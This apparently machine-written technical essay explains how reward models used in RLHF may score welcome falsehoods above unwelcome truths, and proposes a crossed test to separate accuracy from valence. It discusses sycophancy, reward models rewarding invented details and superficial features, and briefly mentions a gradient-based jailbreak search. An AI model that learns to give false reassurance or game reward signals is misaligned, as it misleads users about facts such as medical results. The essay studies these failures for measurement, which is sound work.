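# How reward models confuse accuracy with desirability

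## What a reward model scores, and how accuracy and desirability come apart

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, a stand-in for how much a person would approve of the response. Developers build these models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that helps turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. During RLHF, the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use the scores without further training, by sampling N answers to a prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one (best-of-N).

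People may approve of an answer because it is correct, kindly worded, consistent with what they already thought, or good news. These qualities often occur together, and then it doesn't matter which one the score reflects. It matters when the correct answer is unwelcome. If the reward model gives an answer a lower score because it reports something bad, a pleasant false answer can outscore the true one, and training then pushes the policy towards the false answer.

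### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a rater preferred. Raters find comparing responses easier than scoring them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better. For InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with a reward model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. According to the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the team built the reward model from a language model. They removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the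 result to output a single number.

To get from pairs to numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point more than B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and with a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

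loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

If the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other, the loss for that pair is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other's.

The loss contains only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Say the answers score 5 and 3. Add 100 to both and the gap is still 2, the predicted preference is still 88% and the loss has not moved. In general, if c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt x alone, then

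(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

so the preference data cannot fix c(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on preference pairs without a separate reward model, adds that two reward functions differing only by such a term also lead to the same optimal policy. Best-of-N picks the same answer too.

The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled the answers to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as a developer might when filtering training data. They then subtracted from each score the average that the same reward model gave to other answers to that prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but for all six reward models in their main test, the answers selected with the adjusted scores were worse, by 0.07 to 0.33 points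 on a human helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six models were trained only on pairwise preferences, so the part of the score that the loss leaves free was evidently not random.

Suppose a correct answer about a tumour scores 1 and a correct answer about a holiday scores 4. The reward model may be penalising bad news, or it may score every answer to the tumour prompt three points lower, whether right or wrong. In the second case, best-of-N would still work well, but a filter applied across prompts would discard the tumour answers. Only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can distinguish these explanations.

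The label on a pair also doesn't record why the winner won. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a medical example in which the rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That label alone doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a labeller may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. Raters also disagree with each other. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model has to infer one scale from thousands of these choices, and it can learn to reward whatever regularly accompanied the winning answers.

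### Judges that write out a verdict

Some automatic graders output only a score. Others, called generative judges, are language models that receive the question and one or more answers, often with instructions on what to look for, and write an assessment that ends in a choice or a mark. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) credits generative judges with better accuracy and with reasoning that people can read. "Judge" here covers both types.

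The two types overlap, because developers often want a number from a generative judge too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two commercial judges for a rating ten times and averaged the results. *RRC* (2026) describes using the probability that the judge assigns to the word naming the preferred answer. Generative judges ranked answers much better than score-only models trained on the same preference data, but most of that advantage disappeared when their output was converted into a reward for reinforcement learning. A finding about one type of judge therefore may not apply to the other, or even to the same judge in a different role.

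### Four properties of one answer

Suppose a person's blood test for long-term sugar levels shows 8.2%, and the lab sheet lists 6.5% or more as the range for diabetes. The person types in both figures and asks whether the result is in that range, which it is.

*Accuracy* is whether the response correctly answers the question asked. "Yes, 8.2% is in the range" is accurate and "No, you're below it" is not. Accuracy depends on whether the statement is true, not on what the model believes. The InstructGPT team made the same distinction when it measured truthfulness instead of honesty, because it had no way to determine the model's beliefs.

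*Content valence* is whether the situation a response reports is good or bad. A result in the diabetic range is bad news no matter who reports it or how. "You're below the range" reports something good even if it is false.

*Tone* is the emotion the wording conveys, separate from the facts it reports. "I'm sorry to say that 8.2% is in the range" and "Great that you checked! 8.2% is in the range" report the same bad news in different tones.

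Another property is *agreement with the user*. If the person had added "I'm sure it's fine", the accurate answer would have contradicted them. A welcome answer can also contradict the user, as when someone with a result of 5.4% is convinced that they have diabetes and the accurate answer is that they don't.

Agreement at the expense of accuracy is sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition, a model's tendency to match the user's beliefs over the truth, to Sharma and colleagues. Flattery is also sycophancy, but it is distinct from agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can do either one without the other.

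Researchers have often studied tone and agreement without studying content valence, which is whether the reported fact is good or bad. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of twelve judging biases and illustrated most of them with an arithmetic question. In the tone example, the right answer is "Regrettably, 0.9 is greater than 0.11", and the wrong answer is a cheerful statement that 0.11 is greater. In the sycophancy example, the user believes that 0.11 is greater, and the wrong answer tells them that they are absolutely correct. Nobody is better or worse off because 0.9 is greater, so these examples isolate tone and agreement. But the twelve biases, which range from length and formatting to race and gender, don't include content valence, so a judge could pass the whole benchmark and still mark down answers that report bad news.

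### Where the confusion shows

A report can be accurate or inaccurate, and the fact it reports can be desirable or undesirable, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates them using the blood test, which has two possible results, and two imaginary judges, one who considers only accuracy and one who considers only how desirable the reported fact is.

| Answer | Example | Judge of accuracy | Judge of desirability |
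|---|---|---|---|
| True and welcome | "Below the range" (result 5.4%) | High | High |
| True and unwelcome | "In the range" (result 8.2%) | High | Low |
| False and welcome | "Below the range" (result 8.2%) | Low | High |
| False and unwelcome | "In the range" (result 5.4%) | Low | Low |

The two judges give the same scores in the top and bottom rows. They differ only in the middle rows, which hold the two competing answers to the prompt where the truth is bad. A test set can therefore hide the confusion. If the accurate answer is also the more desirable one in 80% of the questions, the judge of desirability gets 80% of the comparisons right without checking any facts. Likewise, if accurate answers in the training data are nearly always the desirable ones, a network that has learned to score desirability will have only a slightly higher loss than one that scores accuracy.

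Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, faced the same problem when testing whether a model that screens online posts can apply one rule at a time. In their toy illustration, a model that gives the same verdict under either of two rules matches two-thirds of the labels for each, which looks passable, but gets both verdicts right for only one post in three. They therefore report results separately for posts on which the rules agree and posts on which they conflict.

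In this failure, a reward model gives a correct answer a lower score because the fact it reports is bad. It is hard to show that the bad news caused the lower score. To test the effect of tone, a tester can reword the sentence without changing the facts and see whether the score changes. This doesn't work for content valence (whether the reported fact is good or bad), because changing "in the range" to "below the range" makes a right answer wrong unless the lab result changes too. Changing the lab result creates a new prompt, with its own unknown constant in the score. A crossed test, in which good and bad news are each true in half the cases, avoids this problem by taking score differences within each prompt before averaging.

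A bias toward desirable answers can also be too weak to reverse a ranking. A true answer that gives bad news may still score higher than a false one, but by a smaller margin than if the news were good.

### Three things that resemble it

A judge may prefer "below the range" because it cannot tell that 8.2 is more than 6.5. Zhou and colleagues call this a judgment error and distinguish it from bias. In their example, a judge prefers an answer that gives 7 as the square root of 36. The judge has misjudged quality, which can happen without any irrelevant feature of the answer influencing it. Zhou and colleagues define bias as a systematic change in the verdict when something irrelevant to the task varies and the relevant quality stays fixed. To exclude errors of knowledge from their measure, they count bias only on items that the judge got right before they added the distracting feature. They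 criticize some earlier benchmarks for counting both kinds of mistake as bias.

An ignorant judge should go wrong on the 5.4% result about as often as on the 8.2% one, while a judge biased against bad news should go wrong mainly on the 8.2% result. This test doesn't perfectly separate ignorance from bias. An unsure judge might default to the pleasanter answer, in which case both are present. It might also guess "normal" because most results are normal, which is sensible and unrelated to pleasantness. Questions the judge demonstrably can answer give much clearer evidence.

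Raters can reward tact without sacrificing accuracy. Of two answers that both report the 8.2% correctly, a rater may well prefer the one that breaks the news gently and suggests seeing a doctor, and a reward model should learn that preference. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly does not count politeness, warmth and appropriate empathy as sycophancy on their own. It asks whether the support undermines the user's independent judgment or withholds a needed correction. In the blood-test case, the person should still come away knowing that the result is in the range. "It's a touch high, nothing to think about" doesn't tell them that, so a judge's preference for it can't be defended as a preference for tact.

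Some accurate answers, such as working instructions for making a poison, also deserve a low score because of what a reader could do with them. The penalty is for the help they give, and an answer stating how many people a poisoning killed gives no such help, however grim the number. The InstructGPT team had its labellers record separately whether a response contained violent content and whether it encouraged violence or failed to discourage it. Earlier in the project, the team had asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

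There is some evidence that reward models may not distinguish accuracy from desirability. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as the reply. In one small model, "LOVE" scored highest, at about 4.6, and "Hitler" was near the bottom, at −9.5. Those scores are reasonable because the question asks for something good, so a bad answer is also an incorrect one. But words for groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people", also scored very low in the study. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness, in which models perhaps learned to penalize words that often appear in abuse as well as the abuse itself. If they are right, training that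 justifiably penalizes abuse can also unintentionally penalize words that don't deserve it.

### Describing and endorsing

A judge misapplies the penalty for harmful content when it treats describing something bad as endorsing it. A description only reports that something is so, without speaking in favour of it or urging it on anyone. Philosophers of language draw a related distinction between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the phrase, while someone who replies that the claim "the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy" is inaccurate mentions it only to reject the claim.

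In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on pairs of hateful or false posts and replies rebutting them. GPT-4, the best of the three models asked to tell use from mention, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. The mistake carried over into moderation, where GPT-4 flagged as hateful or false 15.8% of the rebuttals it had misclassified and 4.5% of those it had classified correctly.

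Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under one rule in their study, the models had to flag offensive wording on the surface of a post, but allow mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe or dominated the text. On a set of public comments, the four models caught 83% to 94% of the real violations, but their overall accuracy was only 57% to 63% because they also flagged a lot of harmless text. Under a second rule, about whether the author intended harm, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only a quarter of the violations in the same comments. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the labels come from another model's ratings, which human annotators checked on a sample. Still, it is fairly clear that the models gave too much weight to offensive wording and too little to harmful intent.

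All of these systems classified posts as safe or unsafe, which is a different task from scoring answers to questions. A plain report of bad news may also be harder to recognise as innocent than a quotation. "Your result is in the diabetic range" has no quotation marks or "he claimed" to set it apart, and the speaker is asserting that it is true without approving of it.

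## How to test correctness and valence separately

If the facts stay the same, changing an answer from bad news to good news also changes whether it is true, so a tester has to vary the facts as well to separate correctness from valence. The crossed test does this by changing the facts given in the prompt.

Suppose a tester writes two versions of a short pathology report, one with a malignant result and one with a benign result, and follows each with a patient's question about whether the lump is cancer. The reward model then scores the same two answers after each report, one saying the lump is cancer and the other saying it isn't. Each answer is true after one report and false after the other, with no change in wording.

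### Two effects from four scores

The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Report in the prompt | "It's cancer" | "It isn't cancer" | Lead of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 1.3 (true) | 0.7 (false) | D = 0.6 |
| Benign | 2.0 (false) | 4.2 (true) | G = 2.2 |

D is the true answer's lead over the false one when the facts are bad, and G is its lead when the facts are good. Then

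accuracy effect = (D + G) / 2 = (0.6 + 2.2) / 2 = 1.4

valence effect = (G − D) / 2 = (2.2 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.8.

The accuracy effect is the average gain in score from replacing a wrong answer with a right one. The valence effect is the average gain from replacing bad news with good news. That replacement lowers the score by 0.6 points after the malignant report, because the good news is false, and raises it by 2.2 after the benign report, so the valence effect is 0.8 points.

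Rearranging gives D = accuracy effect − valence effect, and G = accuracy effect + valence effect. If the valence effect is larger, D is negative and the false reassurance scores higher than the diagnosis.

That doesn't happen in the example. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores give raters a 0.65 probability of choosing the true answer after the malignant report and a 0.90 probability after the benign one. The narrow lead after the malignant report still matters because real answers also differ in other ways. A false answer that gained 0.7 points for being longer would beat the true one after the malignant report but not after the benign one.

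Each invented score is a baseline for the prompt, plus 1.4 if the answer is true and 0.8 if it is good news. The baseline is −0.1 for the malignant prompt and 2.0 for the benign prompt. Preference training does not determine these baselines, and they do not affect D or G.

The four scores also fit another explanation, in which the reward model gives no bonus for good news but adds 0.6 for a correct answer when the news is bad and 2.2 when it is good. The scores alone can't rule this out, because the two explanations differ only in their baselines. An extra prompt with the result left blank could help. "It isn't cancer" should lead by 0.8 there if the model gives good news a fixed bonus, but should have no lead if the model discounts unwelcome truths. However, most lumps are benign, so the reassuring answer could also lead because it is more likely to be true.

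Different reward models use different scales, so a valence effect of 0.8 may be large for one and trivial for another. Dividing it by the accuracy effect gives a number without units, here 0.57. If the accuracy effect is positive, an unwelcome truth scores lower than a welcome falsehood once this ratio passes 1. Generative judges that only pick a winner have no scores to subtract, but a tester can repeat the comparison with the answers in both orders and use the log-odds of the truth winning instead. Win rates of 65% and 90% correspond to log-odds of roughly 0.6 and 2.2.

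### What the subtraction leaves in

Prompt constants cancel, but anything attached to the answers themselves does not. Say "It isn't cancer" gains k points after either report, because it is longer or because raters saw similar sentences often in winning answers. Then

D = accuracy effect − valence effect − k

G = accuracy effect + valence effect + k.

Adding the two lines cancels the wording bonus k, so the measured accuracy effect is still right. Subtracting them leaves k in, so the measured valence effect equals the real effect plus k. A reward model with a real valence effect of 0.3 and a wording bonus of 0.5 would produce the same measured valence effect of 0.8 as the example.

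*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that reward models respond to several superficial features at once, including length, overconfidence, the position of an answer and redundant whitespace. In *reWordBench* (2025), Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues made minor changes to the inputs of leading reward models. The models' accuracy fell substantially, sometimes to well below chance. If changes that small can reverse a ranking, one pair of sentences can't establish a valence effect.

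A tester therefore needs many paraphrases, chosen so that good news doesn't always come in the same form. The good news should be the longer answer in about half the pairs and the shorter one in the rest. Negation should likewise appear about equally often in good news ("It isn't cancer") and bad news ("The cancer hasn't gone").

Topics where bad news is the usual result can help separate a preference for good news from a preference for common answers. Paraphrasing can't, because every wording of "benign" still describes the usual result for a lump. If a prompt instead gives a lottery ticket's numbers and the winning numbers, the ticket has most likely lost. A reward model that favours common answers will lean towards "lost" for the ticket and "benign" for the lump, whereas one that favours good news will lean towards "won" and "benign".

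The reward model may also favor an answer just because it repeats a word from the report, such as "malignant". This helps the true answer after both reports, so it inflates the accuracy effect but doesn't change the valence effect. Giving the facts as measurements and the answers in everyday words makes it harder for the model to rely on matching words. The question should also give no hint of what the patient believes, or the result will also measure agreement with the user.

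Ten paraphrases of the cancer question cover only one topic, so they share whatever is peculiar to cancer. Error bars should therefore come from the spread between topics.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists separate the same two quantities with signal detection theory, which they use for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal. A radar operator who reports every flicker will catch all the aircraft and raise many false alarms because their criterion is loose, not because their sensitivity is high.

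In the crossed test, a benign report can play the part of the signal, and choosing "It isn't cancer" the part of reporting it. The example reward model has a hit rate of 0.90, because it favours the good news with that probability when the good news is true. Its false alarm rate is 0.35, the probability of favouring the good news when it is false. The usual formulas pass these rates through the normal curve, but the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model makes the match with the crossed test exact. With logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the sigmoid,

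sensitivity = logit(0.90) − logit(0.35) = 2.2 + 0.6 = 2.8

criterion = −(logit(0.90) + logit(0.35)) / 2 = −(2.2 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.8.

Sensitivity is twice the accuracy effect, and the criterion is the valence effect with its sign reversed. A negative criterion means a bias toward reporting good news. The normal-curve versions are about 1.66 for sensitivity and −0.45 for the criterion, which are on a different scale but have the same meaning.

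Overall accuracy does not show this distinction. The example reward model favours the truth with an average probability of 0.77. A second model with D and G both equal to 1.23 would reach the same average without favouring good or bad news. But the example model separates true from false better, and its fault is easier to repair. Subtracting 0.8 points from every good-news answer would make it favour the truth with probability 0.80 after both reports. No such adjustment would improve the second model. In practice, the repair requires a way to recognise good news, which is easy in a test with two fixed answers and much harder in ordinary conversation.

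A criterion of zero isn't always ideal, either. Missing a cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a careful judge might lean towards the bad news when a report is ambiguous, which would make D larger than G. But if nine lumps in ten are benign, an ambiguous report justifies leaning towards the good news. Both arguments are weaker when the report is clear, which is a good reason to keep the reports in a crossed test short and explicit.

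### Rewriting answers instead of facts

The crossed test requires purpose-built prompts, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that works on existing responses. The method, called Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, estimates how much the score would change if one attribute of a response changed and everything else stayed the same. The attribute could be length, complexity or, most relevant here, positive or negative sentiment.

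Let W be 1 for a response with positive sentiment and 0 for one with negative sentiment. The simplest estimate of sentiment's effect on the score, which Reber and colleagues call naive, is the average score of the W = 1 responses minus the average score of the W = 0 responses. This estimate also includes the effects of any other differences between the groups. If helpful responses also tend to be longer, a reward model that rewards only length will appear to reward helpfulness.

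A better approach is to have a language model rewrite each response with the opposite sentiment, then compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. But the rewriting model changes other things as well. Reber and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to change only the sentiment, but it also corrected typos, removed leftover HTML tags and made the prose slightly more formal. The difference in scores therefore includes the effect of those edits.

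RATE deals with this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o turns a positive review negative, then turns the negative version positive again, and RATE compares those two rewrites. Both have had the tidying, so its effect should cancel. Let R be the score, with the prompt held fixed, and let Re(y, w) be response y rewritten so that W = w. The estimate for one response is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has W = 1

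R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if the original has W = 0.

Neither line includes the original's score. Averaging the estimates over all responses gives the average treatment effect. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for W = 1 and W = 0 originals, because removing an attribute may not lower the score as much as adding it raises it.

One test of RATE used an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. In one version of the test, 30% of the words were scrambled in the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites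 gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed close to zero as the share of typos grew, while the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved away from zero.

The cancellation rests on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum of two separate parts,

R = f(prompt, W, features that rewriting preserves) + g(prompt, features that rewriting disturbs).

Topic and language belong in f, and punctuation in g. The other assumption is that rewriting redraws the disturbed features from the same distribution whichever way W changes. If GPT-4o wrote more stiffly when making a text negative than when making it positive, the estimate would still include that difference.

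Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several of the top reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The naive method gave smaller effects than RATE for sentiment and larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness.

They also published sample rewrites with scores from one reward model, ArmoRM, which mostly gives these texts between 0.07 and 0.11. Under the double-rewrite formula, the positive version leads in five of the eight samples of IMDB film reviews, and the average lead is 0.007. In the ten samples from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, the positive version leads in eight and ties in one, and the average lead is 0.020. These are far too few examples for a reliable estimate, but they show what the rewrites changed.

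GPT-4o's rewrites often changed the claim. One IMDB reviewer gave a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and called it the worst movie. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating of 2, so the rewritten review contradicted itself. It scored 0.078, and the version that GPT-4o changed back to "worst" scored 0.084. The positive version quite possibly scored lower because of the contradiction.

The biggest gaps in the HH-RLHF samples also come from replies that no longer worked as answers after the negative rewrite. A list of what a criminal justice degree is "able" to offer became a list of what it is "unable" to offer, and scored 0.039 against 0.109 for the positive rewrite. This sample accounts for about a third of the positive rewrites' total lead across the ten samples. In another, bouillabaisse went from a "wonderful" example of a seafood soup to a "disappointing" one, and the gap was 0.052.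 The gap was only 0.008 for a reply about relaxation techniques, where changing "It's great to try" to "It's frustrating to try" was closer to a pure change of tone.

A positive sentiment effect in RATE could come from tone, content valence or accuracy. Rewriting twice can't separate them, because the claim flips with the sentiment and then flips back. This is mostly harmless for film reviews, where the prompt asks for an opinion and either opinion is acceptable. It matters for a medical answer, because an instruction to make "It's cancer" more positive could produce a kinder sentence or a false one, and RATE would treat both as the same change.

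Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrite instruction affects what RATE measures, and they recommend reading the rewrites to check them. RATE is well suited to testing tone when the instruction protects the facts. It can also supply answers for the crossed test. A tester could have a language model turn "It's cancer" into "It isn't cancer" and back, then score both rewrites after each report. The model would have tidied both answers in similar ways, though any difference in length or negation would remain.

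### Searching for unknown biases

Both methods depend on someone suspecting the right attribute in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to propose the attributes instead. Their search starts with responses to many prompts on one topic, together with their scores. A language model suggests attributes that seem to go with high scores. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute, and the reward model and a generative judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, both assess the resulting pairs. The search keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations on them and repeats.

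For each feature A, Wang and colleagues compute R(A), the average rise in reward when a response has the feature, and J(A), the share of comparisons in which the judge, standing in for human readers, picks the response that has it. They call A a bias if it raises reward on average (R(A) > 0) but the judge picks the response with it less than half the time (J(A) < 0.5).

The search on Skywork-V2-8B, then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, produced 17 candidates across seven of the 20 topics, and 10 of these were statistically significant on new prompts. Some candidates were odd, including one line that began with spelling mistakes, moved on to repeated words and ended with triple spaces between words. Triple spacing raised the reward by 0.41 on the prompts used in that round, although the judge chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

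On questions about events that never happened, the search also found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers quoting named officials. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature, specific invented details about the event. Adding them raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, which for a Bradley–Terry reward model means a predicted preference of about 93% for the embellished answer. The judge preferred that answer in only 16% of comparisons. The reward model was presumably responding to how specific the false answer sounded, since the prompts weren't built to contrast good news with bad.

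None of the 17 candidates concerns good or bad news, but this is weak evidence that Skywork-V2-8B is free of such a bias. Wang and colleagues told the rewriting models not to change the content of a response much, and steered the search away from features that would need major changes, which would rule out turning a malignant diagnosis into a benign one. They also planted known biases in a reward model to test whether the suggestion step would detect them. It did best when a fair share of the sampled responses had the feature and a fair share lacked it. Competent language models will nearly all read a plain pathology report correctly, so their answers would have almost no variation in valence for that step to detect.

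A search for flaws can also miss a reward model's preference for good news. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model compares higher- and lower-scored responses during training and lists defects that the reward model seems to reward. The instructions require each defect to be one that a judge can check on a single response. Good news is a defect only when it is false, and to recognise that, a judge must compare the answer with the facts.

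The choice of standard also matters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures bias by comparing reward models with people. It added a suspect feature to one response in each pair and checked whether the models preferred that response more often than human raters did. On sycophancy, the models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did. If raters also favour good news, a reward model that copies this preference will look well calibrated on this measure, no matter how many false reassurances it ranks first. The crossed test avoids this problem by using the report in the prompt as the standard.

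### How close existing experiments come

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full crossed test on reward model scores, in which the same good and bad news are each true in half the cases. Such a study may exist under different terms, since researchers describe this problem in many ways.

*Negative Before Positive* (2026) includes part of the design needed for this test. It uses 100 pairs of prompts for good news and 100 for bad news, each pairing an emotional message with a neutral description of the same situation. One good-news message is "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today." The good-news and bad-news messages share the same neutral descriptions, so a difference between them can't come from the topic. But the experiment traces how the valence of a user's news affects a language model's internal activity. It doesn't include reward scores or answers that could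 be true or false.

Christian and colleagues came closer to separating correctness from valence when they had ten reward models score replies to questions about the worst thing ever as well as the greatest. An unpleasant word that is a poor reply to one question is a good reply to the other. However, the replies were single words, the questions called for opinions, and the prompts contained no report to establish which answer was true.

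## When the correct answer is something bad

Nearly every direct answer to "What is the worst thing ever?" names something unpleasant. A reward model that gave low scores to anything bad would get this question wrong, and might rank "love" above "war". Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score answers to this question and two positive ones, then compared the scores.

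All ten models date from 2024 and did well on the RewardBench leaderboard. Four build on Google's open language model Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, with sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then repeated the question with "best" and "worst". They had each reward model score every token (a short word or piece of a longer one) in its vocabulary as the complete reply, so nobody had to choose candidate answers in advance. However, many of the replies are half-words or scraps of program code, and a single word can't separate tone from content valence, since a word like "cancer" is unpleasant both as a word and as a thing.

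### How the question changes the scores

Christian and colleagues measured how pleasant each word is using two word lists that are common in psychology. BING marks words as positive or negative, and AFINN-111 gives each word a value from −5 to 5. For each model and question, they fitted one straight line relating sentiment value to reward for the positive words and another for the negative words. The steeper the line, the more the model's scores differ between mild and strong words.

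| Question | Words with higher scores | Steeper line (on average) | Models with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Greatest" | Positive | Among positive words | 8 of 10 |
| "Best" | Positive | Among positive words | 9 of 10 |
| "Worst" | Negative | Among negative words | 5 of 10 |

On "greatest", the difference in steepness was statistically significant across the ten models (t(9) = 2.6, p < 0.05). The models were better at telling good from wonderful than bad from terrible. On "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only half the models showed the reversal.

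The middle column matters most here. On the "worst" question, negative words scored higher than positive ones, so these reward models do not simply penalise negative words. The judge of desirability from the blood-test example would have scored "love" above "war" on all three questions. The individual words show the same pattern. Christian and colleagues subtracted each word's score on "worst" from its score on "best". The word with the lowest result was "cancer" in three models, "abuse" in two, and "sorrow", "suffering", "war", "bigotry" or "warfare" in the other five.

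A weaker bias could still be present. The slopes describe the spread within the positive words and within the negative words, but not the gap between the two groups. For example, "war" could outscore "love" on the "worst" question by much less than "love" outscores "war" on the "best" question.

Christian and colleagues compare the slopes with a finding about how people choose between two holidays, one with striking attractions and striking drawbacks and the other blander. People tend to pick the first both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel, because the question's wording directs their attention to the good features or the bad ones. Raters normally say which response is better, not which is worse, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this leaves reward models less able to tell bad responses apart. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test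 it by training a reward model on "which is worse" labels.

### Adding the two scores

A word's scores on "best" and "worst" can also be added together, and this comes close to the crossed test. Let b(w) be the score of word w on the "best" question and s(w) its score on the "worst" question. Then

[b(love) + s(love)] − [b(war) + s(war)] = [b(love) − b(war)] − [s(war) − s(love)] = G − D.

As before, G is the fitting answer's lead when that answer is good, and D is its lead when it is bad. In an invented example, "love" scores 4 and "war" scores −3 on "best", while "war" scores 3 and "love" scores 0 on "worst". Then G is 7 and D is 3. Across the two questions, the scores sum to 4 for "love" and 0 for "war", and this difference of 4 is twice the valence effect. Each question's baseline adds the same amount to every word's score, so it cannot change the order of the sums.

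To find words that suit both questions or neither, Christian and colleagues published the 20 tokens with the highest sums and the 20 with the lowest for each model, using only tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share. The lists can also serve as a rough test of valence, and they weakly suggest a bias towards good things. Clearly positive words appear in the top 20 for six of the ten models. "Love" is there for all three of the largest models, and other lists include "hope", "freedom", "bliss" and "optimism". None of the 200 top entries names a plainly bad thing. "War", "death" and "cancer" are missing, although they, like "love", are good answers to one of the two questions.

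The lists show only the extremes, and these words might score well for another reason, such as being common. Christian and colleagues found that more frequent English words scored higher in all ten models on "best", in eight on "greatest" and in seven on "worst". Positive words tend to be more frequent, but when they controlled for sentiment, the link remained significant in two models on "best", five on "greatest" and eight on "worst". "War" and "death" are also common words, so frequency probably doesn't explain why they are missing. A proper test would compare the sums for good and bad words of similar frequency. Christian and colleagues have published their scores, so this wouldn't require rerunning the models.

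Most of the highest-ranked words are neither good nor bad. In nine of the ten models, the word with the highest sum is a way to avoid answering: "subjective", "impossible", "depends", "disputed", "debated" or "opinion". In the tenth, "EXISTS" comes first and "subjective" second.

A non-committal word like "depends" is a fair answer to both questions, since people disagree about the best thing ever as well as the worst. An unbiased judge would give it two decent scores, while "love" would get one high score and one low one. Such words would be evidence that a reward model avoids bad answers only if they scored higher relative to a definite answer on "worst" than on "best".

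### Searching for the highest-scoring reply

Scoring every possible reply becomes impractical beyond one token, so Christian and colleagues searched for longer replies with high or low scores. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that security researchers use to find text that makes a chatbot ignore its safety training. The search starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly replaces one token with another, so the number of tokens stays fixed. It proposes replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how the score would respond to small changes in the input. Christian and colleagues ran it on the smallest of the ten models, which has 2 billion parameters and is based on Gemma. They began with replies of two or three tokens, then removed "in one word" from the question and tried longer ones.

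| Question | Highest-scoring reply found | Its score | Lowest score found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Greatest", in one word | "LIFE" | 9.4 | −12.6 | 22.0 |
| "Best", in one word | "JOY" | 8.3 | −12.4 | 20.7 |
| "Worst", in one word | "regret" | 4.6 | −12.5 | 17.1 |
| "Best", any length | Authentic love | 9.7 | −17.0 | 26.6 |
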